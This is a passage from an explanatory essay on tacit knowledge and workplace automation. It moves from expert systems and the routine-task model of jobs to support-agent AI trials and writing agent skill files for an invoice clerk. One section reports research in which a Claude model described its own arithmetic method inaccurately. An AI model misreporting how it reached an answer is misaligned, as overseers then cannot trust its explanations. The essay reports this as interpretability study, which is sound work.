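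The Dreyfuses had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud to him about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although he must have had little attention left to work through rules. Hubert Dreyfus also cited a study in which Air Force psychologists tracked the eye movements of instructor pilots. The pilots taught a rule for scanning the instruments and believed they used it themselves, but they did not.

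Both examples may involve an unconscious process that a programmer could one day describe. But they make it doubtful that an interview would reveal that process, as knowledge engineers needed it to.

MYCIN's result in the blind test counts against the stronger claim that rule-based programs cannot reach the level of experts. The Dreyfuses had a reasonable reply in the case of XCON. The people who had configured Digital's computers before it also worked step by step, taking about ten minutes even for simple orders, so there was little intuition for the program to match. This agrees with the builders' own view of which problems were suitable. Dreyfus seems to have been right about how many experts work, but a program need not copy them. Matsushita's bread machine did not copy the baker, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching some 200 million positions a second,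 which no grandmaster does.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

Economists based a theory of which jobs computers would change on the same limitation. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated each job as a bundle of tasks. A task is a unit of work that produces something, while a skill is part of a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks (Autor and Price, 2013, *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*). Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Quoting Polanyi, they called a task non-routine if people did not understand its rules well enough to code them.

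"Routine" in this sense does not mean common or dull. Driving through city traffic is an everyday activity, but they classed it as non-routine. They also separated manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gave four groups:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
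| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computer-controlled machines replace much of the labour. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect. |

The clerk does routine cognitive work when she compares an invoice with its purchase order, and non-routine work when she suspects an invoice that matches the order but looks odd. Medical diagnosis counts as non-routine despite MYCIN, which makes some sense because MYCIN did one part of a diagnosis after people had gathered the information.

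The model behind the predictions has a simple core. A firm's output *Q* depends on routine labour *L*<sub>R</sub>, non-routine labour *L*<sub>N</sub> and computers *C*:

*Q* = (*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)<sup>1−β</sup> *L*<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>, with β between 0 and 1.

In the model, computers can replace routine labour. As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, and the wage for routine work falls with the price. Each hour of non-routine labour becomes more valuable as the firm gets more routine work done. Some workers therefore move from routine to non-routine tasks. Educated workers gain most if, as the model assumes, they have an advantage in non-routine tasks.

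To test this, Autor and colleagues combined American employment data for 1960 to 1998 with government descriptions of what each occupation required. They scored tasks by percentile, setting the 1960 average at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3. Non-routine analytic work, such as quantitative reasoning, rose by 6.8 points, and interactive work, such as managing people, by 11.5.

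The timing is consistent with computers having caused the shifts. The shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest, but this link was not significant in the 1960s, before computers were common at work. The model could account for 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998. Nearly half of that effect came from changes in what people did within the same occupation, which would not show up in a count of job titles.

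The data scored routine cognitive work by how far a job required people to "set limits, tolerances, or standards", which does not directly measure whether anyone could write the rules down. The clerk's job would score high because of her 2 per cent limit, even though she also relies on judgement that she can't explain. With a broader set of measures, the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s. The overall pattern is still convincing, partly because it appeared among workers with the same level of education as well as between levels.

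### Autor's case for growth at both ends

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor used this reasoning to explain why employment had grown in high-paid and low-paid jobs while shrinking in the middle. Many middle-paid jobs, such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work, consisted largely of tasks that people could describe exactly. Managers, lawyers and engineers relied on judgement and persuasion. Cleaners and care workers needed to see, move about, talk to people and adapt to their surroundings, which most adults find easy but nobody could program.

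More jobs did not always mean higher pay. Professionals' pay rose because computers made them more productive and new ones took years to train. Computers raised cleaners' productivity much less, and many people could take up cleaning, including those who had lost clerical jobs. Autor did not expect middle-skill jobs to keep declining forever. He thought many jobs that mix technical tasks with judgement and personal contact, such as those of medical technicians, would survive because splitting up the tasks would make the work worse.

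He named two ways engineers could get round Polanyi's paradox. One was to simplify the environment until explicit rules were enough. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, robots carried shelves along a controlled floor to workers who picked out the goods. He thought the self-driving cars of the time relied on the same approach, because they needed detailed maps that people had prepared in advance. An accounts department does something similar when it makes every supplier type invoices into an online form that rejects a missing order number. The firm then relies less on the clerk's skill at making sense of odd invoices. Similarly, the assembly plant that Levitt and colleagues studied could build what its workers had learned into the plant itself.

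The other way was machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a person has written. Autor's example was chairs. Nobody can write a definition that covers every chair and excludes everything else, but a program can learn to recognise chairs from many labelled pictures. He reported that some researchers expected larger datasets and faster computers to bring machines up to human performance, while others thought machines would handle typical cases and miss the important exceptions. Autor himself thought the obstacles to replacing people in work that needs common sense remained immense.

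### Software robots in the accounts office

During the 2010s, many companies bought robotic process automation, the last large wave of rule-based software in offices. The "robots" are programs that work through the same screens as an employee, clicking buttons and copying data from one system to another. An accounts department might use one to take the number and amount from each invoice, compare them with the order and schedule the payment. Companies liked this because they did not have to replace their old systems. But someone still had to specify every step, and a new screen layout could stop the robot working. The robot could take over most of a clerk's keystrokes, but she still had to decide what to do with invoices that did not fit the rules.

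### What held until about 2020, and what language models changed

The predictions about routine work held up well. Clerical employment kept shrinking as a share of American jobs through the 2010s. In *Explaining Job Polarization*, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) found that middle-paid occupations lost employment share to both higher-paid and lower-paid ones in all 16 Western European countries they studied between 1993 and 2010. The predictions fit less well at the top of the American wage scale, where Autor noted that growth had slowed after 2000 even though computers kept getting cheaper.

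However, machines were already doing some non-routine work. Autor and colleagues gave reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as an example of a task that programmers could not reduce to rules. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun and colleagues, 1998) described a system in commercial use that had learned from examples of handwriting and read several million cheques a day. The task still fit the definition of non-routine, since nobody had written down the rules, but that no longer meant a machine could not do it.

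Language models overturned the prediction for much of non-routine cognitive work. Autor and colleagues wrote in 2003 that very few computer technologies could "at present" "draw inferences from models, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments", which was a fair description at the time. Language models now do all three, and they draft contracts and suggest diagnoses without anyone having written rules for either. Computers can therefore no longer be assumed to only assist highly educated workers without replacing any of their work. The prediction for non-routine manual work has held up better, because a model trained on text cannot do physical tasks such as cleaning a hotel room.

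Language models have almost the opposite weakness to expert systems. A language model does not need a rule saying that a male patient is not pregnant, but it lacks local knowledge such as the haulier's double billing, which would have been easy to add to an expert system as a rule.

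## Can AI pick up know-how from records of experts at work?

To automate the clerk's job in 1985, the building firm would have had to interview her and turn her answers into rules. Today it could train a model on her past decisions instead. The model might then stop the same invoices she would, without anyone having said what was wrong with them.

Even if nobody has put a skill into words, a model can learn it by imitating recorded work, by using experts' ratings of what it produces, or by trial and error on tasks where a computer can check the result. Developers often combine these methods. Unlike the other two, trial and error doesn't need anyone who already knows how to do the job, which matters a great deal for automation.

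### Imitating recorded work

To imitate the clerk, a model goes through records of her work one piece of text at a time. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next piece, and the training software adjusts the model to make what she actually wrote more probable. The adjustments reduce a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what she wrote. If the model gave her decision to query an invoice a 50 per cent chance, the penalty is 0.69, and at 1 per cent it is 4.6. Over thousands of invoices, the model can reduce the penalty only by picking up whatever in the records predicts her decisions, which may include clues she has never been able to name. Polanyi's medical students learned to read X-rays in a roughly similar way, from cases their teacher could not fully explain.

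A model that only imitates people copies their bad habits along with their good ones, and if it learns from everyone's work, it will mostly predict what an ordinary worker would do. A firm can partly correct for this by giving its best workers' records more weight or by labeling each record with the outcome of the case.

### Learning from experts' ratings

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't describe in advance, as MYCIN's physicians did. Developers of language models use this ability in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They have the model write two answers to the same request, ask a person which is better, and train a second model to predict the choice. The second model gives each answer a score *r*, and the scores translate into a probability:

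P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to choose either, and if one leads by 2, the rater has an 88 per cent chance of choosing it. Once the predicted choices fit the real ones well enough, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, without the rater ever having to give a reason.

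Experts can also write a scoring guide that lists what a good answer should contain, and another model can mark thousands of answers against it. A guide for letters to suppliers might give points for quoting the order number and deduct them for hinting at fraud without evidence. This uses much less of the expert's time, but the guide contains only what the expert could put into words, so it is partly codification.

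A weakness of ratings is that they record what looks good to the rater. A clerk can judge whether a letter sounds right, but she may not know whether the supplier will answer it.

### Trial and error without an expert

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without using any human games. It started with the rules and more or less random moves, and played millions of games against itself. In each position, a neural network rated the possible moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search used this output to look ahead. The software then adjusted the network so that its move ratings better matched the results of the search and its estimates better matched the actual result of the game. After about four hours of training, AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

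DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) compared a network trained on the games of strong human players with a similar one that learned only by playing itself. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one beat it after a day of training. So a program can be worse at predicting what experts will do and still do the work better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a firm must capture its experts' know-how before it can automate their jobs.

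Board games are an easy case, since the rules settle who has won. Mathematics is more interesting because computers can now check many proofs line by line. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed. About 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service.

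In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". AI also wrote a draft in ordinary mathematical prose, but *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that it ran to 250,000 pages and that Alpöge thought it wrong to dump it on mathematicians.

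No mathematician could have taught a machine these proofs, because none knew them. But unlike AlphaZero, the models did not start from nothing. Language models first learn from human writing, including a great deal of published mathematics, though OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company trained this one. One of the October papers proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie in a narrower strip than anyone had previously shown. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human know-how was therefore probably important to the results, even though they went beyond what any human knew.

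Much depends on whether results can be checked. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a set of research problems whose answers needed long arguments in specialised fields. Its *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company used specialists' feedback to conclude that at least five of its attempts were probably right. Most office work is more like this than like chess, as no program can check whether a letter to a supplier was tactful. But some office work has checkable results. Software either passes its tests or doesn't, and auditors sometimes recover money that a firm should not have paid. A system that learned to predict those recoveries might find the haulier's double billing even if the clerk never mentioned it.

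### A support assistant that learned from the best agents

The most detailed evidence on learning from recorded office work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered questions by text chat for an American company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small firms in the United States. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, mostly because the agent had to work out what was wrong. Software learned from the transcripts of the stronger agents' chats, so these agents did not have to meet anyone to pass on their know-how, unlike the sellers whom Sandvik and colleagues paired up.

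The assistant used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The assistant's developer, a separate AI company, fine-tuned the model on past chats labeled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it had taken. It gave more weight to chats by top performers. It then trained the model further to prefer replies that showed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language. So the system learned from imitation, information about results and, apparently, some form of rating.

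During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's internal documents. Only the agent could see the suggestions, and the agent could edit or ignore them. When the system had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, and 1,636 of the agents got access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's results before and after with those of agents who did not yet have it. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, an increase of 15 per cent on a starting level of 1.97. Chats became almost four minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved hardly changed, and neither did customer satisfaction. (The 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave an average gain of 14 per cent, a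 figure that still circulates.)

The gains went mainly to less skilled and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more problems an hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly. Agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with more than a year in the job did not improve. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

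The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were a little less satisfied. The researchers think the AI's suggestions may have distracted these agents, or that accepting an adequate reply may have been easier than writing a better one. All groups followed the suggestions more often over time, including the top agents, who had the least to gain from them.

### Did the agents learn anything?

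Agents might have become faster only because they were copying the suggestions. The researchers could check this because the assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours. During large outages, agents who had previously used it still finished chats about 15 to 25 per cent faster than they had before it arrived. The benefit was small if the outage came a month after an agent got access, and it grew by the third month. It appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning.

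The agents seem to have learned, because their gains did not disappear when the software stopped, as they should have if the agents had only been relying on it. But outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and the chats that came in during outages may have been different.

The researchers also compared agents' writing by converting the text of their chats into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then measuring how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical. High-skilled and low-skilled agents scored 0.55 against each other without the assistant and 0.61 with it. That increase is larger than it sounds, because even a single agent's chats in different months scored only 0.67. The low-skilled agents' writing changed more than the high-skilled agents' did, so the increase seems to have come mostly from them. But the measure is also affected by changes in what customers were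 asking about, and the researchers call this part of the evidence only suggestive.

All of this fits the explanation that know-how passed from the best agents to the weakest through the transcripts. It also partly fits another explanation, that novices who can't find the right document will gain from any system that finds it, no matter whose chats the system learned from. Testing between the two would require comparing the assistant with an otherwise identical one trained on average agents' chats, which nobody did here. The results by topic also fit both explanations. Chats became 14 per cent shorter for moderately rare problems and about 10 per cent shorter for the most common ones, presumably because even new agents can already handle common problems such as password resets.

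Managers mostly decided who got the assistant first, so access was not random, but a pilot in which the company assigned about 50 agents at random gave similar results, as did most of the researchers' other checks. The main finding therefore seems sound for this company. GPT-3 is very weak by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. The study does show that transcripts can hold useful know-how that people had not written down as instructions.

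### Trials since then

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report the closest thing to a repeat, with a larger sample and proper random assignment. In early 2024 the Chinese retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant, trained on past chats and order details, suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, but only at the start of a chat.

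The gains were much smaller than in the American study. Agents with access to the assistant identified the problem 8 per cent faster, which saved about three seconds, and finished the chat about 1 per cent faster. Customers rated them slightly higher but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The estimated effects of using them were about four times as large as the effects of having access, but repeat contacts still did not fall. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules fixed what agents could offer, so the assistant could improve the conversation without improving the remedy.

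Weaker agents again gained most, and this time the best agents did noticeably worse. Among the top fifth, average ratings fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and repeat contacts rose by almost one percentage point. The lowest fifth gained 0.81 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with an average gain of only 0.04 unless the groups had very unequal weights in that average, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size. The top agents used the suggestions least, so blind reliance on them is an unlikely cause. The researchers think the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once, because they spent longer away from each customer after using it.

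AI does not always help the weakest workers most. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a sales trial in which a chatbot dealt with customers first and filtered out those who weren't interested. The less skilled sales staff were left with harder cases, which took them longer. That chatbot took over part of the job, whereas the support assistants advised workers as they did it.

Records can also help people learn without telling them what to say. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a financial services company where an AI tool gave feedback on call-centre agents' performance to guide their training. As with the support assistant, people gained knowledge that they might keep if the software were removed.

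### What never reaches the records

Support chats are unusually complete records. The transcript contains almost everything the agent and customer say to each other, and the company knows within the hour whether the agent solved the problem. The clerk's records leave out more. When she doubts an invoice, she phones the site foreman, but the accounts system shows only that she approved it twenty minutes later. A model trained on those records might learn to approve such invoices after a short wait.

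Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, gives a comparable example from finance. For years Volkswagen secretly fitted its diesel cars with devices that cheated emissions tests, and when this came out in 2015 its share price fell by nearly 30 per cent within days. No forecast based on past prices could have predicted the fall, because nothing in the prices reflected the secret. Askitas also argues that language models remix what people have already expressed and do not invent. The mathematical results of 2026 show that this was too strong as a general claim. But a proof follows from definitions that are already public. More reasoning won't recover the foreman's opinion of a particular delivery, because nothing in the accounts system implies it.

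The obvious way to fill gaps in the records is to record more of the work, including phone calls and screens, though workers may object or change what they say. Even a complete recording wouldn't show that a clerk considered stopping an invoice but let it through, or what she had noticed.

### Results that come late or not at all

Giving more weight to the best agents' chats worked because the company could tell who its best agents were. In many kinds of work, nobody learns for years whether an expert's judgement was good. A lawyer who drafts a 25-year lease may have retired before anyone tests the difficult clause, and by then property law and the firm's clients will have changed.

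Records may contain very few examples of fraud. Suppose the building firm pays 20,000 invoices a year and discovers a fraud about once every three years. A decade of records would contain 200,000 invoices and three confirmed frauds. A model that approved every invoice would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Some labels would also be wrong. If the clerk stops an invoice and the supplier withdraws it, the firm may never learn whether it was fraud or an error. If she pays a fraudulent invoice and nobody notices, the records will show a correct approval. Pooling records from many firms would provide more examples, and a general model has already learned something about invoice fraud from public writing, but neither would show what is normal for this firm's suppliers.

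Developers can instead train AI on an earlier sign of success, such as a customer's rating. The danger is that ratings can rise without more problems being solved. In the Alibaba trial, ratings went up, but just as many customers came back with the same problem.

When results arrive late, learning by trial and error suffers even more than learning by imitation. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without doing any harm, but a firm can't approve doubtful invoices for ten years to see which ones were fraudulent. It could let a model practise in a simulation, but whoever built the simulation would need to know how fraudsters behave, which is the knowledge the firm lacks. Getting an agent to keep learning after it is deployed is a separate problem that remains difficult.

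### Copying actions without the reasons

Even with complete records and clear results, a model that imitates experts may learn the wrong lesson. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Adding the dashboard to recordings of the road makes the model worse at driving, because it can predict braking very well from the light and so may fail to brake for a pedestrian.

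The clerk phones the foreman because she knows that the operations director approves every invoice he receives. A model could learn from her emails and call logs that invoices in the director's budget need a call to the foreman. If a careful new director arrived, the clerk would stop calling, but the model would still treat the calls as necessary because nothing in its training connected them with the old director's habits. One written sentence explaining why she calls would prevent this, which is a good argument for combining records with some account of the reasons.

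Small mistakes can also build up when a model works through many steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed a learner that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would meet. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the expected number of mistakes over *T* steps would be about ε*T*. In the worst case it grows with ε*T*² instead, because one mistake can lead to a situation the expert never got into, where the records contain no example to copy. With a 1 per cent error rate and 20 steps, that means 4 expected mistakes rather than 0.2. For example, a clerk with eleven years' experience rarely has to apologise for accusing the wrong supplier, so a model won't learn how to do so from her emails.

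This helps to explain why it is easier to suggest a reply than to run a whole conversation. In the two assistant trials, a person could discard a bad suggestion before it did any harm. Alibaba later tested a system that handled chats itself, in an August 2024 trial involving 647 workers (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). The company let the system take only standardised problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats, and assigned a worker to supervise each one. Chats got shorter, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat that the system handled.

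Supervisors could usually rescue a chat when the system couldn't solve a technical problem. They did worse, and put in less effort, when the software called them in because the customer was already angry. Wang and colleagues do not test whether errors had built up as Ross and Bagnell describe, but late rescues worked less well than early ones. The models of 2026 are much better at long tasks than the one Alibaba used. Developers have also found ways to deal with such errors, such as asking experts what they would do in situations the model has got itself into, or adding trial-and-error training so that the model practises recovering.

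### Does the model have tacit knowledge?

A model that has learned to stop suspicious invoices can do something it can't fully put into words, which sounds like Polanyi's definition of tacit knowledge. It may even describe its own method incorrectly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The Air Force instructor pilots were mistaken about their own eye movements in much the same way.

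The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts the comparison but doesn't think it is good news. In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021), he complained that researchers had swung from systems that knew only what people told them to systems that had to learn everything from data, including things people could have told them. He argued that this made the systems hard to instruct and question. Language models are easier to instruct, because anyone can tell one about the haulier in a sentence, but they are still hard to question.

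According to the philosopher Martin Davies, a system tacitly knows a rule only if a single internal state causes all the behaviour that the rule describes. Davies thought neural networks would fail this test, but Céline Budding argued in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that the design of language models allows them to pass it. On this definition, whether a model has tacit knowledge is partly an empirical question. If one internal state makes a model flag all duplicate loads, its developers might find that state and correct it, and the model should also catch a new haulier that uses the same trick. If the model has instead memorised separate cases, it may miss duplicates from a new supplier.

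Collins's objection concerns collective tacit knowledge, not how the machine works internally. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) he argued that computers would not master human language until they were embedded in human society as people are. Language models have since become fluent from text alone, which casts doubt on that prediction. Collins, a sociologist, had himself spent years among gravitational-wave physicists. When he answered technical questions about their field, most of the physicists who compared his answers with a real colleague's could not tell which were his. He could not have run their experiments, and he had learned from conversation as well as reading. Still, his example makes it less surprising that a model can pick up much of a field's judgement through its language.

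Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, prefer to compare a model with a library or a market, which lets people use information that others have gathered, rather than treat it as something that knows. The knowledge behind a good answer belongs to the many people who wrote the training text and the tens of thousands who rated the model's answers. They also expect such models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new. This is consistent with the support assistant, which had nothing to suggest on topics with too few past chats. The new mathematical proofs are a poor fit, probably because a reliable check can lead a model well beyond what it could find by imitation.

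Very little of this dispute matters to a firm that can check the results. A model that catches fraudulent invoices is useful whatever philosophers call the cause. The dispute matters more when nobody can check the results quickly, because the firm then has to trust how the model reached its decision. An accurate explanation would help, but the addition example shows that the firm can't assume the model's own explanation is accurate.

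Whether or not models can have collective knowledge, Collins's point implies that they will keep needing people to learn from. What builders regard as sloppy rather than crooked changes over time, and a model learns about the change only from people still doing the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw an early form of this problem at the support company, where the best agents increasingly accepted suggestions based on their own past chats. The researchers worried that these agents would contribute fewer new solutions for later versions of the assistant to learn from, although they found no decline in the assistant during the study. Askitas expects the same problem on a larger scale if AI displaces the people whose work it learns from. If the building firm lets its clerk go and trains nobody to replace her, the records of her judgement will end, and after a few years the model will be comparing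 new invoices with what used to be normal.

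## How is an expert's know-how written down for an AI agent, and how much does it help?

The clerk's records show that she phones the foreman but not why, so there is still a case for asking the expert, as the builders of expert systems did. The answers are far easier to use than they were in 1985, because a language model can read ordinary English and supply the common sense itself, but getting good answers from the expert is still hard.

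### Asking experts how they work

Simply asking experts to describe what they do works badly. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to explain a complex procedure. Surgeons who described it from memory unintentionally left out almost 70 per cent of the information that a novice needs to perform it. People stop noticing steps they have repeated for years, including many of their decisions.

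Researchers can count a step as omitted only if another expert, or a better question, has revealed it. The missing 70 per cent therefore consists of things that surgeons could put into words with some help. That is encouraging for a firm that wants to write down what its clerk knows, but the figure does not measure how much knowledge would remain that nobody could put into words.

Methods for getting experts to reveal how they work go under the name of elicitation, and the best-developed family is cognitive task analysis, which looks for the cues and decisions behind a job as well as the actions. More than 100 variants exist, according to the research organisation Global Cognition, but they share the same broad phases of preparation, elicitation and analysis. With the invoice clerk, it might go like this:

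1. The analyst reads the written procedure and a sample of old invoices, so as not to spend the clerk's time on what is already on paper.
2. The clerk works through a morning's invoices while the analyst watches and asks her to think aloud.
3. The analyst asks about one difficult invoice in detail.
4. The analyst drafts a list of steps and decisions, and the clerk corrects it.
5. Somebody else tries to process real invoices from the draft and notes where it fails.

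The third step usually follows the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. The interviewer asks the person to tell the story of a single incident that tested their experience. The interviewer then goes back over the story to build a timeline, stopping at each decision to ask what the person noticed, what else they considered and what a beginner would have got wrong. "Tell me about the last invoice you stopped" will probably produce more than "how do you spot a fraud?" People may still fill gaps in their memory with what they think they must have done, as the Air Force instructor pilots did. The analyst can partly check for this by watching the clerk at work.

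Video can also help experts recall what they know. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* used video clips in interviews with nine experts about coronary bypass operations, and identified 33 decision points, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* examined how doctors insert a catheter into a vein in the neck. The researchers started with one interview, surveyed 13 people, and had three experts check the list while performing the procedure on a simulator. The final list had 29 steps, at least six more than any published one, and 39 decision points. The survey added no steps but supplied most of the decision points. One expert seems to have been enough to identify the actions, but the knowledge of what to watch for was spread across many people.

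This is awkward for the building firm, which has only one clerk. Surgical researchers can use one expert's account to fill gaps in another's, but the work is slow. According to *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide to writing surgical assessments, an analysis should involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months. Militello (2026), who helped develop one of the less demanding versions in the 1990s, describes it as a set of methods for practitioners who have never studied cognitive psychology. Even so, few firms would pay an analyst to study how one person handles invoices.

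A language model could do much of the interviewing instead. It costs little, and it can read a year of the clerk's records before it asks anything. If she approved an invoice only after a twenty-minute pause, it could also ask her why while she still remembers the phone call that caused the delay. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many steps AI and trained human interviewers recover from the same expert, so for now it is only a reasonable hope that a model could do this job well.

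### A skill for the invoice clerk

Once somebody has the answers, they usually give them to an AI agent by writing them up as an agent skill. According to *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025 and gave it to a foundation in October 2026. Agents from several companies can now load the same skill folder.

The folder must contain a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description. At the start of a task, the agent loads only the name and description of each available skill into its context window. If a skill looks relevant, the agent loads the rest of its SKILL.md and opens the folder's other files as needed. This saves space, but the agent may never use a skill with a vague description.

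Here is a short one for the clerk's job:

```
---
name: check-supplier-invoice
description: Check a supplier's invoice and prepare it for
  payment. Use for goods, haulage and site services. Do not
  use for staff expenses.
---

# Check a supplier's invoice

1. Compare the invoice with the purchase order and the
   delivery record.
2. Search for duplicates by invoice number. For hauliers, also
   search by load and delivery date, because one of them
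   sometimes bills a load twice under a new number.
3. Pass a difference of up to 2 per cent if rounding or a fuel
   surcharge explains it. Query anything else with the supplier.
4. If in doubt about a delivery, phone the site foreman before
   asking for approval.
5. Get approval from the manager whose budget will pay, then
   schedule the payment.

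## Stop and ask a person if
- the supplier's bank details have changed
- the invoice looks unlike this supplier's earlier ones

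## Files
- suppliers.csv: known quirks, and when someone last checked them
- find_duplicates.py: runs the searches in step 2
```

An afternoon's interview could produce this file, and an agent that followed it would catch the haulier, which the official procedure does not. It still misses several things the clerk knows:

- The last stop condition names her best judgement without explaining it. An agent has to supply its own idea of what "unlike" means, and a folder of past invoices would help it more than extra adjectives.
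- Step 4 gives the phone call without the reason, because the clerk did not care to write down what she thinks of the operations director. Nobody who reads the file can tell when the call has stopped being necessary.
- The file does not say who is approving invoices for whom this month, and it would be wrong by next month if it did.

The list of suppliers' quirks is a more hopeful case. Recording each quirk wasn't worth ten minutes of the clerk's time, but an agent could draft the entry whenever she corrects the agent, and she would only have to glance at the result. If that works, a lot of knowledge that was too trivial to write down can be recorded.

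### Two specialists and a plotting agent

Siemens sells software that helps engineers compare simulated designs for things like car batteries and electric motors. Few users have the expertise to plot the results in a way that supports a decision. In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert Domain Knowledge?* (2026), Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues tried to put that expertise into an agent. They interviewed two specialists, one in the software and one in data visualisation, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked both to walk through their usual process, and used example tasks to draw out the rules the specialists applied.

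The software specialist gave rules with a clear condition, such as checking that the optimisation has settled on an answer before interpreting it, and the team turned these into Python functions. The visualisation specialist's advice left more to judgement, and the team wrote it into the model's instructions. For example, a plot of progress over time should show the best design for reference and no more than two variables, with dashed lines for any that have not settled. Early tests suggested that neither the functions nor the instructions were enough alone.

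Twelve evaluators, most of them engineers or programmers, then scored plots from the agent and from a baseline in five scenarios. The baseline was a language model that could look up manuals and code examples but had none of the specialists' rules. On a scale from 0 to 3, the agent's plots averaged 2.60 and the baseline's 0.85. In one scenario the baseline put 14 quantities on a single axis that ran from about −10<sup>99</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>98</sup>, making the plot unreadable.

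The team chose the five scenarios from a larger set of examples, and the baseline was weak enough that almost any sensible advice would have helped. Ulan uulu and colleagues describe the results as expert-level, but in their own comparison with a human expert's plots, the agent was worse at choosing which designs to show and could not pick out outliers. They also call the design principles tacit, although the specialist stated them in an interview of about an hour. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge, which nobody had asked for until then. Still, two conversations improved the plots strikingly.

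### Skills from what a colleague leaves behind

Sometimes the expert has already left and only the records remain. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, describe a free program from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that turns a person's work traces into a skill:

1. The user gives the colleague an alias, adds a short description, and supplies chats, emails, documents, review comments or screenshots. The program can import material from Slack and several Chinese workplace apps.
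2. A language model extracts two things from the material. One is how the person works, including their standards and rules of thumb. The other is how they communicate, such as when they push back.
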